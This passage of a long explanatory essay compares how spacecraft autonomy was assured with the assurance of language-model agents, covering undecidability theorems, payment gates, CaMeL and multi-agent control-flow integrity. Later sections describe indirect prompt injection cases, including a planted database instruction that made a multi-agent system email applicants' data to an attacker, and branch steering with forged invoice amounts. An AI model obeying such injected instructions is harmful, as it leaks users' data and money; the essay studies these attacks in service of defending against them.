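The planner could only decline to schedule something, the executive could withhold a command, and the flight software could refuse a command or override everything above it. But Cichy and colleagues describe the flight software's protection as "not foolproof" and wanted the upper layers never to rely on it.

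Layers help most when they fail independently, and these were not fully independent. To keep the planner and executive consistent, the team generated some of the executive's checks from the planner's model, so a wrong constraint in the model would produce a wrong check. In one published example, a comment in the planner's code says that an instrument's cover must be open for calibration, but the rule beneath it requires the cover to be closed. The generated check contains the same comment and the same rule, so if the rule is wrong, the check would not have caught the error.

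The team responded with a separate safety monitor for ground tests, written by programmers who did not know the planner's or executive's models. The monitor read the commands the system issued and tracked whether they broke any safety or operating constraint. It could catch an error that the two models shared, but not a hazard that the reviewers had missed, because its constraints came from the same review.

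### Baseline, random and extreme tests

The team had limited time, so it prioritized safety tests. Cichy and colleagues write that missing a picture would be unfortunate but tolerable, while endangering the satellite would be intolerable. The invented spacecraft has the same division between an argument for survival and one for the mission.

Each test covered seven simulated days. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* (2005) lists 38 parameters, 22 for the state of the satellite and 16 for its goals and surroundings. Even with only two values per parameter, there would be 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion. With five values per parameter, testing each pair of values separately would still have taken 17,575 cases. The team planned to cut these to fewer than 100 with the all-pairs method that the Remote Agent's testers had used.

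The tests started from a baseline scenario containing all the actions the software was expected to command. If a baseline test failed, the cause was easy to trace because the engineers already knew what should happen. For the random tests, a computer drew each parameter from a bell curve centred on its normal value. For example, the acceptable starting time of an observing window was within ten minutes of normal, so the standard deviation was five minutes and about 95% of the draws fell inside the range. Other sets of tests favoured extreme values, including failure conditions.

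In a final group of tests, the simulator could alter any parameter at any moment while the software was running, whether or not the software had sent a command, to imitate a fault or an event outside the planner's model. The engineers did not have to explain why a reading changed, so they could test the response to some causes that nobody had listed. But they could alter only the parameters that the simulator contained.

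In the first six months, the automated tests covered more than six years of simulated operations, or a little over 300 seven-day cases. Before a version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on ordinary workstations, a month on more realistic computers and a week on the flight testbeds, which ran the real flight software. The team also introduced the system in stages, trying cloud detection in orbit in March 2003, checking the command path in May and running plans made on the ground in July, before the satellite made its first autonomous observation in January 2004.

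### Twenty-five anomalies

By July 2005 the software had produced about 25 anomalies over more than 22 months, according to JPL. The mission lost pictures in four of them. The satellite had taken more than 2,700 autonomous pictures by then, or roughly 700 for each such failure. The figures come from the developers, who stress that many anomalies were minor and that they had not originally intended the software for continuous use.

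Mistakes in the planner's and executive's models caused more anomalies than anything else. EO-1 had no high-fidelity testbed, so the team built simulators, which contained several wrong assumptions about the satellite. Chien writes that most of the anomalies were systems engineering problems that showed up in software, not ordinary programming errors.

One modelling mistake appeared in early flight tests. The instruments received commands several seconds after the executive sent them, a serious delay when a picture takes eight seconds. The ground testbeds only simulated the instruments' responses, so nobody had seen the delay before flight. The team measured it over several flights and changed the model so that the executive sent commands earlier.

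One of the layers was also weaker in flight. The executive was supposed to check the satellite's state before and after each command, but the data did not always arrive quickly enough, so the team left out several checks for time-critical commands. JPL acknowledges that, without them, the executive sent commands much as the original fixed sequences had done.

*Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes two more serious anomalies. In November 2003 the satellite's data recorder switched off near the end of a picture, while the satellite was out of contact. The processor had been 80% busy at this point on the ground but was 100% busy in flight, so a background task that checks memory for errors could not run. If that task stopped for more than eight seconds, a fault response turned the recorder off.

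None of the available documentation mentioned this response, and engineers found it only by reading the code. The response was unnecessary because the task could safely pause for much longer, so they changed it to record an error message instead. The safeguard caused the failure by assuming that eight seconds without a memory check meant something was wrong, which shows that adding safeguards can also add false assumptions.

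In January 2005 the planner crashed during an apparently idle period, again while the spacecraft was out of contact. As designed, a fault response restarted the processor that ran the autonomous software, and EO-1 returned to normal control. The ground team could not reproduce the crash, but it examined the changes in the latest release and found that a feature for summarising pictures had been writing data into the planner's memory. The autonomous software ran on the recorder's processor, not the main computer, which limited the damage such a fault could do.

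The investigators set a time limit in both cases. If they had not explained the recorder's failure within three weeks, they would have resumed flight tests despite the risk of a repeat, but they found the cause after two and a half weeks. For the planner's crash, the suggested limit was two weeks. The team was prepared to fly software with a known but unexplained fault, which would make little sense if its confidence had come from a complete model. By the second incident, the team had seen a year of successful operation, and it trusted the satellite to survive a repeat.

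### Landings with no safe mode

A lander close to the ground cannot switch off its engines and wait for instructions. Descent lasts minutes, and the spacecraft has to finish it with whatever model it carries. If safe mode and ground repair explain much of EO-1's record, false assumptions should do far more damage during a landing. The loss of three landers supports this.

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The craft sent no data during its descent, so the JPL review board that reported in 2000 could identify only the most probable cause. Each of the three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could trigger a sensor, and the software stored the false signal. When the software began to act on the sensors at 40 metres, it would have treated the stored signal as a landing and turned the engines off. The lander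 would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The false assumption was that a contact signal always meant contact. Hardware engineers knew about the jolt, but the software requirements did not mention it or require the software to discard earlier signals. S was therefore at fault, since the project already had the missing fact about the world. A test of the legs might have exposed the problem, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly, and the team did not repeat the part in which the legs unfolded after correcting the wiring.

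Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. The agency's inquiry, published in 2017, found that the craft swung more violently under its parachute than simulations had predicted. Its rotation sensor reached the top of its range and stayed there longer than expected. The guidance software kept adding up the false reading until its estimate of the lander's tilt was wrong by about 165 degrees, so it calculated as if the lander were nearly upside down.

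The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software calculated an altitude several kilometres below the surface. It then released the parachute, fired the engines for about three seconds and started the routines for a landed craft, while Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 kilometres up. The fault was in K, whose predictions about the parachute and the sensor were wrong. S also lacked a check to reject altitudes below the ground. That check would have worked even if nobody knew why the number was wrong.

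The first lander in the Hakuto-R programme, built by the Japanese company ispace, tried to land on the Moon in April 2023. As it descended, it passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude suddenly rose. The measurement differed so much from the software's estimate that a filter designed to protect against broken sensors treated the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on. The lander slowed almost to a stop about 5 kilometres above the surface, where its software estimated its altitude as zero. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

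The false assumption was that a large jump in measured altitude meant a faulty sensor. It may have been reasonable for the original route, but ispace moved the landing site after the design review, which made K false, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. As with EO-1's recorder, the failure came from a protective measure.

R was sound in all three cases, since everyone wanted the craft to touch down slowly. The errors were in what engineers believed about the world or in how they turned those beliefs into software rules.

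### Requirements errors on Voyager and Galileo

Three crashes cannot show how common such errors are, because they were chosen for being crashes. Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) examines a broader sample of 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Few were coding mistakes confined to one part of a program. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because programmers misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft.

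Most documented software requirements belong to S, so proving that the code met them would not have exposed an error like Mars Polar Lander's stored signal.

Lutz's evidence is limited to errors found in testing before launch, so it reveals little about errors that got through. It also comes from conventional software, without a planner that makes its own schedules. But a planner depends even more on written knowledge of the spacecraft, and a decade later the most common anomalies on EO-1 were also mismatches between the spacecraft and what engineers had written down about it.

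### Whether a missing assumption counts against the closed world

A defender of the closed-world view can reasonably reply that in every one of these failures, engineers could afterwards write down the missing assumption and test for it. The rule for Mars Polar Lander is a single line that discards old signals. ispace could add cliffs to its simulations. EO-1's engineers found an undocumented eight-second limit because somebody had written it into code they could read. On this account, a spacecraft's world is closed enough, and the failures happened because teams filled in the model carelessly or ran out of time. NASA's Phoenix, which reused a lander closely related to Mars Polar Lander, touched down safely on Mars in 2008.

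The reply shows that engineers could have expressed the missing facts in the terms they already used, such as seconds, metres and sensor readings. This is an important difference from domains where nobody can say precisely what went wrong even after a failure. But adding a fact after it has caused a failure is weaker than having a complete model, because assurance before launch depends on knowing the facts in advance. ispace corrected the assumption behind the loss of its first lander, but it lost a second, Resilience, in June 2025 when a laser rangefinder produced valid readings too late for the craft to slow down.

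The list of missing facts does not necessarily get shorter, either. On EO-1, anomalies were generally more frequent after a new software version, because each version added new activities and new ways to go wrong. Full retesting took months and found little, so for later versions Chien and colleagues concentrated on what had changed. They had uploaded only four versions in about 18 months, and between versions they could ask operators to avoid a known problem.

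The protections that the sceptics credit also depend on limits that engineers imposed, which weakens the sceptics' account. EO-1's safety monitor could read commands, and its flight software could reject dangerous ones, because the satellite had a fixed set of commands whose effects engineers understood. The specialists could list more than 80 hazards because they had three years' experience of operating that satellite, and because a list of harmful states is much shorter than a list of everything that might cause them. Even safe mode requires someone to have identified a state that is safe to hold.

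The evidence therefore fits an explanation between the two views. Spacecraft teams did not have a complete K, and EO-1 operated for years with a K that was wrong in several places. But the teams had bounded commands, a short list of outcomes to prevent, and, for most of a mission, a state in which the spacecraft could wait while people found out which assumption had failed.

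## The view that language-model agents cannot be assured in advance

People who doubt that language-model agents can get comparable assurance before release think nobody could write a list of hazards, like the one for EO-1, for a program that reads email and runs code.

Part of their case predates language-model agents. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) argues that learned components make it hard to write down any of the three things a verification tool needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. These correspond roughly to the specification S, the domain knowledge K and the requirement R. The paper takes its examples from self-driving cars. Language-model agents add difficulties that cars do not have, beginning with the input they receive.

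### Inputs without a list of parameters

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a message is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 English words. Each position can hold any token, so the number of possible messages is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Most of these are gibberish. But if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ messages.

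Nobody can test a noticeable fraction of the cases a language-model agent could face, but the same was true of the Remote Agent. Its testers ran 289 cases in six weeks. At that pace, running all 30 billion or so combinations of their test values would have taken about 12 million years. The wider range of goals they considered had about 6 × 10⁶⁶ combinations, while a computer running a billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶. The number of possible cases therefore cannot by itself explain why the Remote Agent could be assured and a language-model agent could not.

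The Remote Agent's testers had a list of parameters and used all-pairs selection to choose a small sample of tests to represent the whole. The same method fails on raw text. If each of the 1,000 positions is a parameter with 100,000 values, any two positions can hold 10 billion different pairs of tokens. Each test covers only one of those pairs, so all-pairs testing would take at least 10 billion tests. Passing them would also mean little, because nobody has reason to think that an agent's behaviour depends on which tokens are in positions 12 and 700.

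The planner's testers could also choose a few values from a wide range. They tried six turn lengths between 30 and 1,200 seconds, and could reasonably expect a turn of 350 seconds to behave much like turns of 300 and 400. Messages can't be ordered in this way. "Send the file to Priya" and "Don't send the file to Priya" differ by one word, while two requests with the same meaning may share no words. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about existing guarantees for language models, which cover small changes to the tokens but not rewording that preserves the meaning. Guarantees that covered rewording would need a measure of how far apart two behaviours are, and nobody has an adequate one for behaviour that depends on meaning.

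Smith and colleagues write that a tester would ideally have a coverage metric that sorts inputs into classes the system handles in qualitatively the same way, so that one test from each class would be enough. They had no such metric for their planner, and they chose many of the test values by intuition. As a result, they had high confidence in the planner for inputs close to the expected mission and very low confidence for other sets of goals.

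The planner and the agent therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large. The planner's testers knew every type of goal that could reach it and could study the domain model to work out where its plans would change. Someone testing an email agent can also list features to vary, such as the sender, the subject, the tools the task requires and whether the message contains instructions. But the list is a guess about which features of a text affect the model, and an omission may go unnoticed until an unusual message arrives.

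### Actions as wide as computing

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks programs built on learned models by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What the developers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the course of the program | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths to follow | What each path does |
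| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to put into it | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code that the agent can reach, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. A fully autonomous agent can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

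The Remote Agent had no learned model, but its planner would fit the multi-step agent level, since it chose among 11 activities that engineers had written. A language-model agent with a shell, a tool that runs any command a person could type into a computer, is in effect at the top level. Its developers have supplied only one function, but the model can put an entire program into it. A browser has a similar effect, because it gives the agent access to any service a person can use through a web page, including services that run code.

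Listing hazards becomes very difficult at the top level. Engineers knew what each of EO-1's commands did, whereas a shell command can do anything that software can do. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a language-model agent's possible failures are open-ended and that nobody can list them all when designing it.

Approving actions one at a time is not enough either. An agent permitted to read a private file and publish a web page can leak the file by doing one after the other. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations that seem safe individually could combine in harmful ways. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) similarly shows that two agents that are each provably safe alone can behave unsafely together. The Remote Agent's developers could reason from the parts of a plan to the whole only because the domain model constrained how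 the parts combined.

### Surroundings that include adversaries

Verifiers do not always need a detailed model of the environment. Seshia and colleagues describe the usual practice of letting the modelled environment do more than the real one can. The Ames group did this when it checked the Remote Agent's executive, by allowing any property of the spacecraft to fail at any moment. Software that passes under those conditions will also pass under the milder ones it actually meets.

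This practice fails in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to name all the variables that matter, and a generous model produces too many false alarms to be useful. If every other car in the model may swerve at any moment, a checker will find a crash for every possible design.

A generous model of an email agent's environment allows any text to arrive at any time. If some text would cause the language model to misuse its tools, the checker reports a violation. Engineers who verify a car can dismiss many such reports because few drivers swerve into others on purpose, but they cannot dismiss them for the email agent, because an attacker can search for text that causes the misuse and send it. Mitchell and colleagues call this hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to hand over confidential information. Radiation strikes a spacecraft's strong and weak circuits alike,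 and engineers can estimate how often. An attacker who finds a weak point will keep using it, so a failure that is rare in ordinary testing may become common after release.

Test results are consistent with this view. Bensalem and colleagues cite one set of safety tests in which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%, and a set of security tests in which some attacks succeeded more than 84% of the time. They do not treat these figures as proof of their argument. The figures describe particular agents, and a better agent could score much higher even if no one could say which texts would still defeat it.

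### Tasks that are not requirements

Bensalem and colleagues use the example of a care-home robot whose instructions come from a language model. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check the residents' hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A program can check the rooms and the time, and also the rest periods if somebody supplies a timetable. But the caregiver has not defined "wellbeing" or specified when a resident needs water or whether the robot should wake someone who looks ill. On a spacecraft project, engineers would settle these validation questions in writing before anyone built the software, whereas the robot has to settle them while it works.

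Seshia and his co-authors raised a related problem with learned components. They asked how to specify software that distinguishes people from other objects, and suggested that for some tasks writing a specification may be impossible. They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. "The car stays a minimum distance from every object while moving" is precise, and it does not mention the component that recognises objects. The equivalent for an email agent might be "no message goes to an address outside the company." A program can check that rule, but an agent could obey it and still move the wrong meetings.

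The system itself is also harder to describe. Seshia and colleagues point out that engineers doing conventional verification know exactly what the system is, because somebody designed the program or circuit. A developer can read every number in a language model, but nobody wrote those numbers to meet a specification, so the model has no equivalent of the rule that the camera stays off while the heater is on.

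### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Taken together, these points show that developers of language-model agents lack several things that spacecraft engineers had. Whether this makes assurance infeasible depends on the meaning of the word, which can be any of the following:

- *Impossible in principle*: no procedure can do the job, however much time and memory it has.
- *Computationally intractable*: a procedure exists, but on some large cases it would take longer than anyone could wait.
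- *Not yet practicable*: nobody has a method that works at an acceptable cost, but no known result rules one out.

The argument from the four conditions supports only the claim that assuring language-model agents in advance is not yet practicable. Nobody has a coverage metric for text today, but this does not show that nobody can devise one. Showing that advance assurance is impossible would require a theorem, and several authors offer theorems about undecidability.

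### What undecidability rules out

The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. Take any property that depends on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can always tell which are which. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which has three steps:

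1. Take any program M and input w, and choose a program q that has the property. Assume that a program which never produces a result lacks it. (If it has the property, choose a q that lacks it, and the same argument works in reverse.)
2. Build a new program that first runs M on w. If M stops, the new program goes on to behave exactly like q. If M never stops, the new program never produces a result.
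3. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on w. An algorithm that could always detect the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem concerns the results programs return, but a program can do damage without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) therefore proves a version for the sequence of actions a program performs.

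Franco and Gershenson apply the idea to agents. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program p on a computer and, once p has finished, runs a dangerous program q. The agent does something dangerous exactly when p stops, so anyone who could always predict the danger could also solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes from the agent's tools, since the language model itself always finishes producing its next piece of text.

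*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. The program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, but only a proof of the conjecture would show that the program will never open the safe. Watching a program can therefore show that it has broken a prohibition, but cannot always show that it never will.

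These theorems are correct, but they also apply to spacecraft. The Remote Agent's testers thought verifying their planner was undecidable in general, although they thought some requirements might be provable, and NASA still let the Remote Agent control a spacecraft. Seshia and colleagues also expect verification of AI-based systems to be undecidable in general. Their example is a system that combines discrete switches with continuously changing quantities, such as a heater and the temperature it controls. It involves no learning, and many spacecraft carry heaters. Undecidability therefore cannot be what separates spacecraft from agents.

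Undecidability did not stop the engineers, because the theorems rule out only a single procedure that judges every program correctly. An engineer needs a verdict on one program and can redesign the program if the verdict is unclear. Rice's theorem did not prevent the proof about the invented spacecraft's heater and camera, which had to examine only three states.

Several of the papers that prove undecidability reach a similar conclusion. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that suitable restrictions on the programs a model may write can make their behaviour decidable again. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that it always stops, instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model. Pérez-Acle shows that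 a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, not a classification of every program. It can accept or refuse any others. For example, a gatekeeper might accept only programs that have no loops and call only approved functions. It would reject the Goldbach program, which may well be harmless, without having to decide whether the conjecture is true.

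A doubter can answer that people want agents with a shell precisely because such agents can write any program, including ones with loops. This is a fair objection, but the gatekeeper can always be safe by refusing what it cannot clear, so the objection concerns how much useful work it would refuse.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that hard cases seldom arise by chance and are mostly constructed on purpose. This is less reassuring for an agent than for a planner, because an attacker can supply such a program. But if a gatekeeper refuses doubtful programs, the attacker gets only a refusal.

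### Large but finite

Real computers have limited memory, and developers can limit how long an agent runs. Within such limits, a checker can decide whether a program halts, because a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever, and the checker can detect this. Franco and Gershenson accept that safety then becomes decidable, but they prove that the problem is still PSPACE-complete, even for someone who has a full description of the agent. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that no algorithm can solve all such problems quickly.

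Pérez-Acle is more direct about how long checking takes. If every program must finish within a time limit, a checker can always get an answer by running the program until the limit. But any checker that is always right must spend nearly that long on some programs, so checking a program with a one-hour limit may take almost an hour.

These are worst cases, and the Remote Agent had bad ones too. Smith and colleagues note that the planner's search grew exponentially, so there would always be problems it could not solve in time even though a plan existed. They aimed to show that it would succeed on all the most likely problems and a high proportion of the rest. They could still make a useful claim about the cases that mattered because they knew roughly which cases those were.

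Spending an hour checking a program that runs for an hour might also be reasonable. But an agent's programs act on things outside the computer. A checker can run a sorting program to the end and see what it does, but it cannot do the same for a program that emails a supplier unless it can simulate the supplier's reply. The bound on running time therefore helps only if the checker also has a usable model of the environment.

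### Probabilities in place of proof

Bensalem and colleagues make a narrower claim, that a checker working at only one stage lacks information available at another, and that no improvement to the checker can fill the gap. Before a care-home robot sets off, a checker can compare its plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, but it cannot yet detect that one of the rooms is closed for a clinical procedure. Once the sensors have reported the closure, a checker can cancel that visit, but it cannot determine how hard the robot's arm will press when it hands someone a glass. Only a check during the movement can do that. The argument is convincing for robots, but it is less clear that an email agent, which makes no physical movements, needs the last stage.

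They propose a separate check at each stage, each with its own estimated probability of success. The chance that at least one check fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, whether or not the failures are related. If three checks each work 99% of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97% of the time. EO-1's engineers also used several layers, but they did not try to estimate the combined probability of success.

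The 99% figure is hard to obtain. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the steps are not independent samples and the standard statistical bounds do not apply. The probabilities must also be estimated again whenever the language model changes. If the same model does the work at several stages, one fault can affect them all, much as EO-1's automatically generated checks could inherit an error from the planner's model. The 97% bound still holds in that case, but it may be too cautious to certify a system that is safe enough. Bensalem and colleagues describe these as open research problems, not as reasons to give up.

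They also call yes-or-no certification of a whole system "ill-defined" because language models choose words partly at random. This goes too far, because "The agent never emails the payroll file" is either true or false even of a program that makes random choices: either some possible run sends the file or none does. Franco and Gershenson treat the random choices as one more input, which removes the ambiguity. The difficulty is that a language model usually gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability, so unless something outside the model blocks the email, the answer will nearly always be that some run sends it. The probability that a run sends it is more useful, but only if someone can estimate it.

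### What each author's argument supports

| Source | Sense of "infeasible" | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Franco and Gershenson | Impossible in principle with unlimited computing, intractable with limits | Weaker notions of safety |
| Pérez-Acle | Impossible in principle for exact rulebooks, costly with a time limit | A gatekeeper that may refuse harmless programs |
| *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* | Impossible in principle for unrestricted programs | Checking restricted programs |
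| *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* | Impossible in principle for one procedure that judges every program | Proofs about particular programs |
| Melo and colleagues | Impossible in principle for an arbitrary finished model | Guarantees built into the architecture |
| Seshia and colleagues | Probably undecidable in general, otherwise not yet practicable | Narrower problems, and checks during operation with a verified backup |
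| Bensalem and colleagues | Impossible for a single layer, not yet practicable for several | Estimated probabilities of safety |
| Leahy and colleagues | Not yet practicable | New verification methods, which they expect engineers to find |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Not yet practicable | Agents whose code the developers control |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as people hand over control, and they find no clear benefit in handing over all of it. They would therefore keep agents below the level at which a model writes and runs its own code. They do not argue that anyone has proved verification impossible, and they call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits.

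## The view that a closed world can be built around a language model

Nobody can list what a language model will do with every possible email. Some engineers think this matters less than it seems, because a model can affect the world only by sending requests to other software. They would leave the model unverified and verify a small conventional program that every request must pass through. EO-1's flight software similarly rejected dangerous commands from any source.

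A hypothetical agent makes the proposals easier to compare. It reads a small company's email, finds the invoices and pays them. Anyone can email it, so a fraudster can send a false invoice or write instructions telling the agent to transfer money. Security researchers call the second attack an indirect prompt injection, because the instructions reach the model inside material that it reads for another purpose.

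### A gate in front of the bank

The simplest measure is to give the agent narrow tools. Suppose it has only two, one that fetches messages and one that makes payments. The payment tool accepts only a supplier's name, an amount and an invoice number, so the model cannot enter a bank account. A short program, the gate, looks up the account in the company's register of suppliers. It refuses any payment to a supplier missing from the register, any payment above £2,000 and any payment that would take the day's total above £5,000.

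The argument for this design has the form K, S ⊢ R. R is that the agent never pays out more than £5,000 a day and never pays an account outside the register. S is the gate's list of refusals. K contains three assumptions:

- The agent has no way to move money except the payment tool.
- The bank carries out each request once, for the stated amount.
- Only the company's staff can change the register.

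R follows from K and S without any assumption about the language model. R would hold even if the model chose suppliers and amounts at random, or if an attacker dictated every word it produced. The worst an attacker could do is make the company pay its own suppliers £5,000 a day that it does not owe.

The company wanted more than R. It wanted the agent to pay each genuine invoice once, in full and on time, which the gate cannot check. Like a spacecraft's safe mode, the gate can be verified with a short proof because it only has to meet a weaker requirement.

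K can also fail. If the agent has a browser that holds a login for the bank, the payment tool is no longer the only way to make a payment. Ma and Schmid (2026) assume in *SecureClaw*, their security design for agents, that trusted components handle every external action and every read of sensitive data. They point out that inspecting a tool's inputs achieves little if the model's software can reach the same service another way, and that some tools have no inputs to inspect.

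Their design also deals with two weaknesses of a plain gate. The model's software might alter a request after a rule has approved it, and it might pass on confidential text that it has read. In their example, an agent sends an invoice to an approver:

1. A trusted gateway fetches the invoice, stores it and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, the amount and the due date.
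2. The model plans with the summary. It can pass the reference number to other tools, but it cannot use the number to open the invoice.
3. The model proposes to send the invoice to a certain address. The gateway writes out the complete request, including the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice, and a policy engine approves or refuses exactly that request.
4. A separate program, the executor, is the only component that can send email. It checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not served before. Then it fetches the invoice and sends it.

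If the recipient changes after the approval, the action no longer matches what was approved and the executor refuses it. As long as the trusted components work, the executor carries out only actions that the policy approved, and the model sees nothing of the invoice beyond the summary. The policy may still be too loose. A rule that lets the agent write to any colleague also lets it send the invoice to the wrong one, and Ma and Schmid do not claim that every permitted action is what the user intended.

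### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

A gate limits the damage a misled model can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents the mail's contents from determining the agent's actions. It builds on software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models, one that makes the plan without ever reading untrusted text and another that reads this text but has no tools.

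Suppose the user asks the invoice agent to pay this month's bill from Harbour Paper if it is under £500, and then to tell Dana. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the latest message from Harbour Paper, asks the reading model for the amount due, pays it if it is below 500 and sends Dana a message.
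2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It keeps the email in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The reading model finds the amount and returns it as a number.
4. The interpreter labels the number with its source, an outside email, and with the people who may read it. Anything that the program computes from the number inherits these labels.
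5. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the inputs and their labels to a security policy, a small Python function that allows or refuses the call.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file, an ordinary agent may follow it. Under CaMeL, the instruction might confuse the reading model, but that model can return only a number, and no line of the program accesses the payroll file.

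*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this guarantee and calls it control-flow integrity, a term from computer security. The agent's tool calls, and their order, stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which branch the program takes but cannot add a new one. CaMeL in effect restores a bounded plan space for each task, because a person or a program can read everything the agent might do before it opens any email.

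Some attacks remain possible even with control-flow integrity. A forged message could give the amount as £480 when the company owes £180, and the program would pay £480. A forged amount of £600 would stop a payment that was due. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering, since the attacker picks among paths that the planner wrote for legitimate purposes. The planning model may also have misunderstood the request, in which case the interpreter will run the wrong program as written.

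The labels and policies are meant to protect the data. In the previous section's example, an agent reads a private file and then publishes a web page. The file's text keeps a label listing its permitted readers wherever it goes, so a policy can block the agent from publishing it.

Payments are harder. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, gives the example of a rule that no payment may take its recipient or amount from an untrusted source. The rule blocks the forged £480, but it also stops the agent from paying any invoice that arrives by email unless the user types in the amount, which removes much of the reason for having the agent. The company could instead accept amounts from email up to a limit, or only when they match an order in its own records. Somebody has to decide which untrusted values may reach which tools, and a proof about the interpreter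 cannot settle that. A 2025 paper on such designs, quoted on Willison's blog, describes them as constraining agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" and presents the trade-off as worthwhile.

### Several agents, and screens instead of tools

Developers increasingly divide a task among several agents, with one agent instructing the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system keeps the guarantee if each agent runs CaMeL. Their system had a coordinating agent that took the user's request, a database agent that looked things up, and a notification agent that sent emails and chat messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants by chat. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

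The planning models of the coordinating agent and the database agent never received the planted instruction, and neither agent's plan changed. But the coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as a request from its user, so its planning model received the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The system leaked the data even though every agent kept to a plan based on input it treated as trusted.

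Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that a system lacks control-flow integrity if it has more than one agent, has at least one tool that returns untrusted text, and lets users ask for any tool's output to go into a later call. In such a system, some request will put untrusted text into an instruction that another agent trusts. To prevent this, they send instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent gets the data in variables that its planning model cannot read.

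They tested both arrangements on a benchmark with 949 attack cases for each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. With CaMeL in each agent, 0.2% succeeded, and with the separate channels none did. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the boundary between agents, which may explain why so few got through it.

The proof covers the design, but the program that implements it has a known flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable stays at "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. The researchers who model-checked the Remote Agent's executive faced a similar gap between the simplified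 version they searched and the code that flew.

Fixed plans also depend on tools with definite meanings. Foerster and colleagues applied the method to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. A call to send an email has an obvious effect, and a policy can check the recipient. A click at a certain position may log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen, so a policy has little to check. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and relied on the fixed plan alone.

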